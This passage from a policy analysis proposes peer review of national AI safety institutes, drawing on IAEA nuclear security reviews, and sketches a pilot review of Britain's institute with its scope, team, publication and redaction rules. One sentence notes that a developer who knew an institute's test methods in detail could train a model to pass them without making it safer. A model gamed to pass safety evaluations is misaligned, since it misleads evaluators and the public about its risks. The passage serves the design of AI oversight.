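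### What the host could show them

Reviewers could do much of their work without seeing secrets, since an institute's legal powers and vacancies are rarely confidential. They would need more sensitive material to learn whether the institute tests models well and whether anyone acts on its warnings. Companies share unreleased models with institutes under agreements that may forbid disclosure to third parties. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons can produce results that are themselves dangerous. Security services may also control some of the evidence.

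The IAEA deals with a similar difficulty in its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which has reviewed countries' nuclear security since the mid-1990s. At a government's request, foreign specialists compare its security rules with international guidance. They usually also visit a nuclear site to examine its guards, barriers and alarms, and can review its computer security. A detailed list of weaknesses would help a thief or saboteur, so the IAEA keeps the report confidential and the government decides whether to release any of it.

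Even rival powers have accepted these terms, with the United States hosting an IPPAS mission in 2013 and China in 2017. The American mission included a research reactor at NIST, the agency that now houses the American AI institute. Governments will evidently let foreigners examine sensitive arrangements if the government being reviewed controls what happens to the report. But confidentiality makes it easy for a government to ignore the advice, because parliament and the press cannot ask about findings they have not seen.

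Anthropic has agreed to give some outside evaluators more control over publication. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

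These terms are a better model for an AI peer review than IPPAS's, because the host can remove a sensitive detail without suppressing the whole report. But even narrow redactions can remove a lot, as they did from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Like METR, peer reviewers should therefore have the right to tell readers whether the review's conclusions rely on the missing material.

| Evidence | Obstacle | Possible arrangement |
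|---|---|---|
| Laws, budgets, vacancies and procedures | Few | The host sends them before the visit |
| When companies gave access to each model | Confidential agreements | Companies allow the release of dates without product details |
| Test report on an unreleased model | Commercial secrecy | Reviewers read it at the host's office, or choose a model that the company has since released |
| Tests for help with weapons | National security | Reviewers with security clearance read the results, and the others examine only the procedure |
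| The model file itself | Theft | Reviewers do not receive it |

Companies would have to agree to some of this. Institutes could add a peer review clause to their next agreements with companies, so that they would not have to ask for permission before every visit. A company might refuse because it has a legitimate worry about its secrets, or because it does not want anyone to find out how it responded to a warning. The reviewers' report should at least record the refusal.

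Rivalry between states is harder to handle. Trager and colleagues warn that governments might use a monitoring organisation to gain access to leading companies' technology, and note that countries are believed to have used the IAEA this way. A peer review would expose less than a company inspection. But even an institute's test methods could be valuable, because a developer who knew them in detail might train a model to pass without making it safer.

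China let an American join its IRRS team in 2025, which is somewhat encouraging. However, regulating power plants is less closely tied to military competition than advanced AI is. Hatz cites Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing complex technology required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A review of how China registers chatbots might therefore be possible long before a review of how it tests for cyberattacks.

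### A small first review

The plan below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. Britain would be a suitable first host because its institute is large and was open about its July incident. According to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham also wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Other governments might take his effort more seriously if Britain had opened its own institute to review.

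| Element | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Scope | How Britain tests the most advanced models, covering the AI Security Institute, the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Standard | A short list of requirements that Britain accepts in writing before the visit |
| Team | Eight people: one each from the Canadian, Japanese, Kenyan and EU members of the network, two regulators from the nuclear and aviation industries, an assessor of testing laboratories, and a computer security specialist |
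| Leader | One of the two regulators, who has taken part in an earlier peer review in their own field |
| Documents | A self-assessment of at most 50 pages, the dates of access to each model, a list of tests that staff wanted to run but could not, and the records of three serious warnings |
| Preparation | February to April 2027 |
| Visit | Two weeks in June 2027 |
| Publication | The full report by 30 September 2027, with every redaction marked and explained |
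| Follow-up | One week in June 2028, with a public list of what remains unfinished |

The most important part of the review would be following three of the institute's serious warnings to their outcomes. Britain would give the team a list of all the serious warnings the institute had issued over the past two years, with sensitive details removed. The team would choose the three, because Britain would probably pick cases that ended well. The team would also ask the companies involved for their side, though they could decline.

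Britain could correct factual errors in the draft but could not delay publication beyond the agreed date. It could remove only material that would identify junior staff, reveal a company's unreleased product, or help someone attack a computer system or make a weapon. Publication in September would give other governments two months to use the report before Guterres's deadline for a global framework.

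Travel would cost about $80,000, assuming $10,000 per reviewer. Staff time would cost much more, because the review would take experienced people away from testing for several weeks. That would be reasonable for one trial, but the network should see whether the trial produced anything useful before committing all its members to the same work.

The most serious objection is that the review could do harm by reassuring people. Half the reviewers would come from bodies that face many of the same pressures as the British institute. These reviewers might praise the institute's tests and suggest a few better procedures. Ministers could then cite the report as a reason not to give anyone the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. The 2007 review of Japan may have had a similar effect when it approved NISA's independence.

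The team could reduce this risk by giving no overall verdict and by starting its report with a list of the powers that no British authority has. Ministers might still quote only the praise, and members of parliament would need the full text to correct them. The reviewers should not go unless Britain accepts the publication rule before the visit.
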